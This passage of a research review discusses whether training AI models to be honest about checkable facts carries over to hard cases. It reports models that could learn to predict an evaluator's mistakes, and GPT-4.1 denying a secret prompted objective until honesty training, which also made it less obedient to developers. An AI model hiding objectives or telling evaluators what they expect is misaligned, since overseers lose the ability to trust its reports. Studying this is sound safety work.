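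Friedl and colleagues prove that even with perfect checks, a training method that has no preference between models that do equally well in training may produce one that predicts the evaluator instead of answering honestly. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a model can learn to predict, a model that earns the highest possible reward must predict the evaluator. For an overseer, a smaller set of reliable checks may therefore be safer than a larger set with predictable errors. The theorem about perfect checks shows that dishonesty is possible, but not how likely it is. Real training methods may favour one kind of model over the other, so experiments are needed to find out how well honesty carries over.

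Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) report the most encouraging evidence in *Spilling the Beans*. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, correctly in half of them, and then said truthfully whether its answer was right. They then gave the model longer tasks with an objective it was told to keep secret. In one task, it had to book flights only on American Airlines, even though those flights cost far more.

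When questioned afterwards, the original model always denied having a hidden objective. The trained model almost always admitted it, and falsely confessed in at most 1% of cases where it had none. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives it admitted with the share of its confessions that were true, was 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0 for the original. It also revealed between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task. None of the training examples involved hidden objectives, so honesty about checkable facts had carried over to a quite different kind of question.

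A further experiment suggests that this worked largely because the model was trained to say what it believed. Li and colleagues built another training set from hard questions on which the model consistently gave the same wrong answer. Most of the carry-over disappeared when they trained the model to say that these answers were wrong, which was true but not what it believed. When they instead trained it to say what it believed, even though this was false, much of the carry-over returned. Spot checks reward agreement with the truth, so they may do little to teach honesty on questions where the model is sincerely mistaken.

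The result has limits. The hidden objectives came from the prompt, and a model might be less able to describe an objective it had acquired in training. The training also made the model less obedient. When a user's request conflicted with the developer's instructions, it followed the developer 61% of the time, down from 72%. It may therefore have made some of its confessions because it was less likely to follow the instruction to keep quiet.

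Canavan and colleagues found less consistent transfer. They trained a simple classifier on a model's internal states, using easy statements about which of two numbers is larger, and applied it to sequences of computer commands. The classifier ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 67% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter model. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

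*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on easy tasks can reliably replace supervising hard ones only if someone can check that the training transfers, which requires better ways to evaluate the hard tasks. An overseer can partly check this by keeping the hardest questions it can verify out of training and using them as a test. In the code example, the engineer could train the model on obvious faults and test it on subtle ones that took a team weeks to find. A model that had learned to predict the engineer's first impression would miss the subtle faults.
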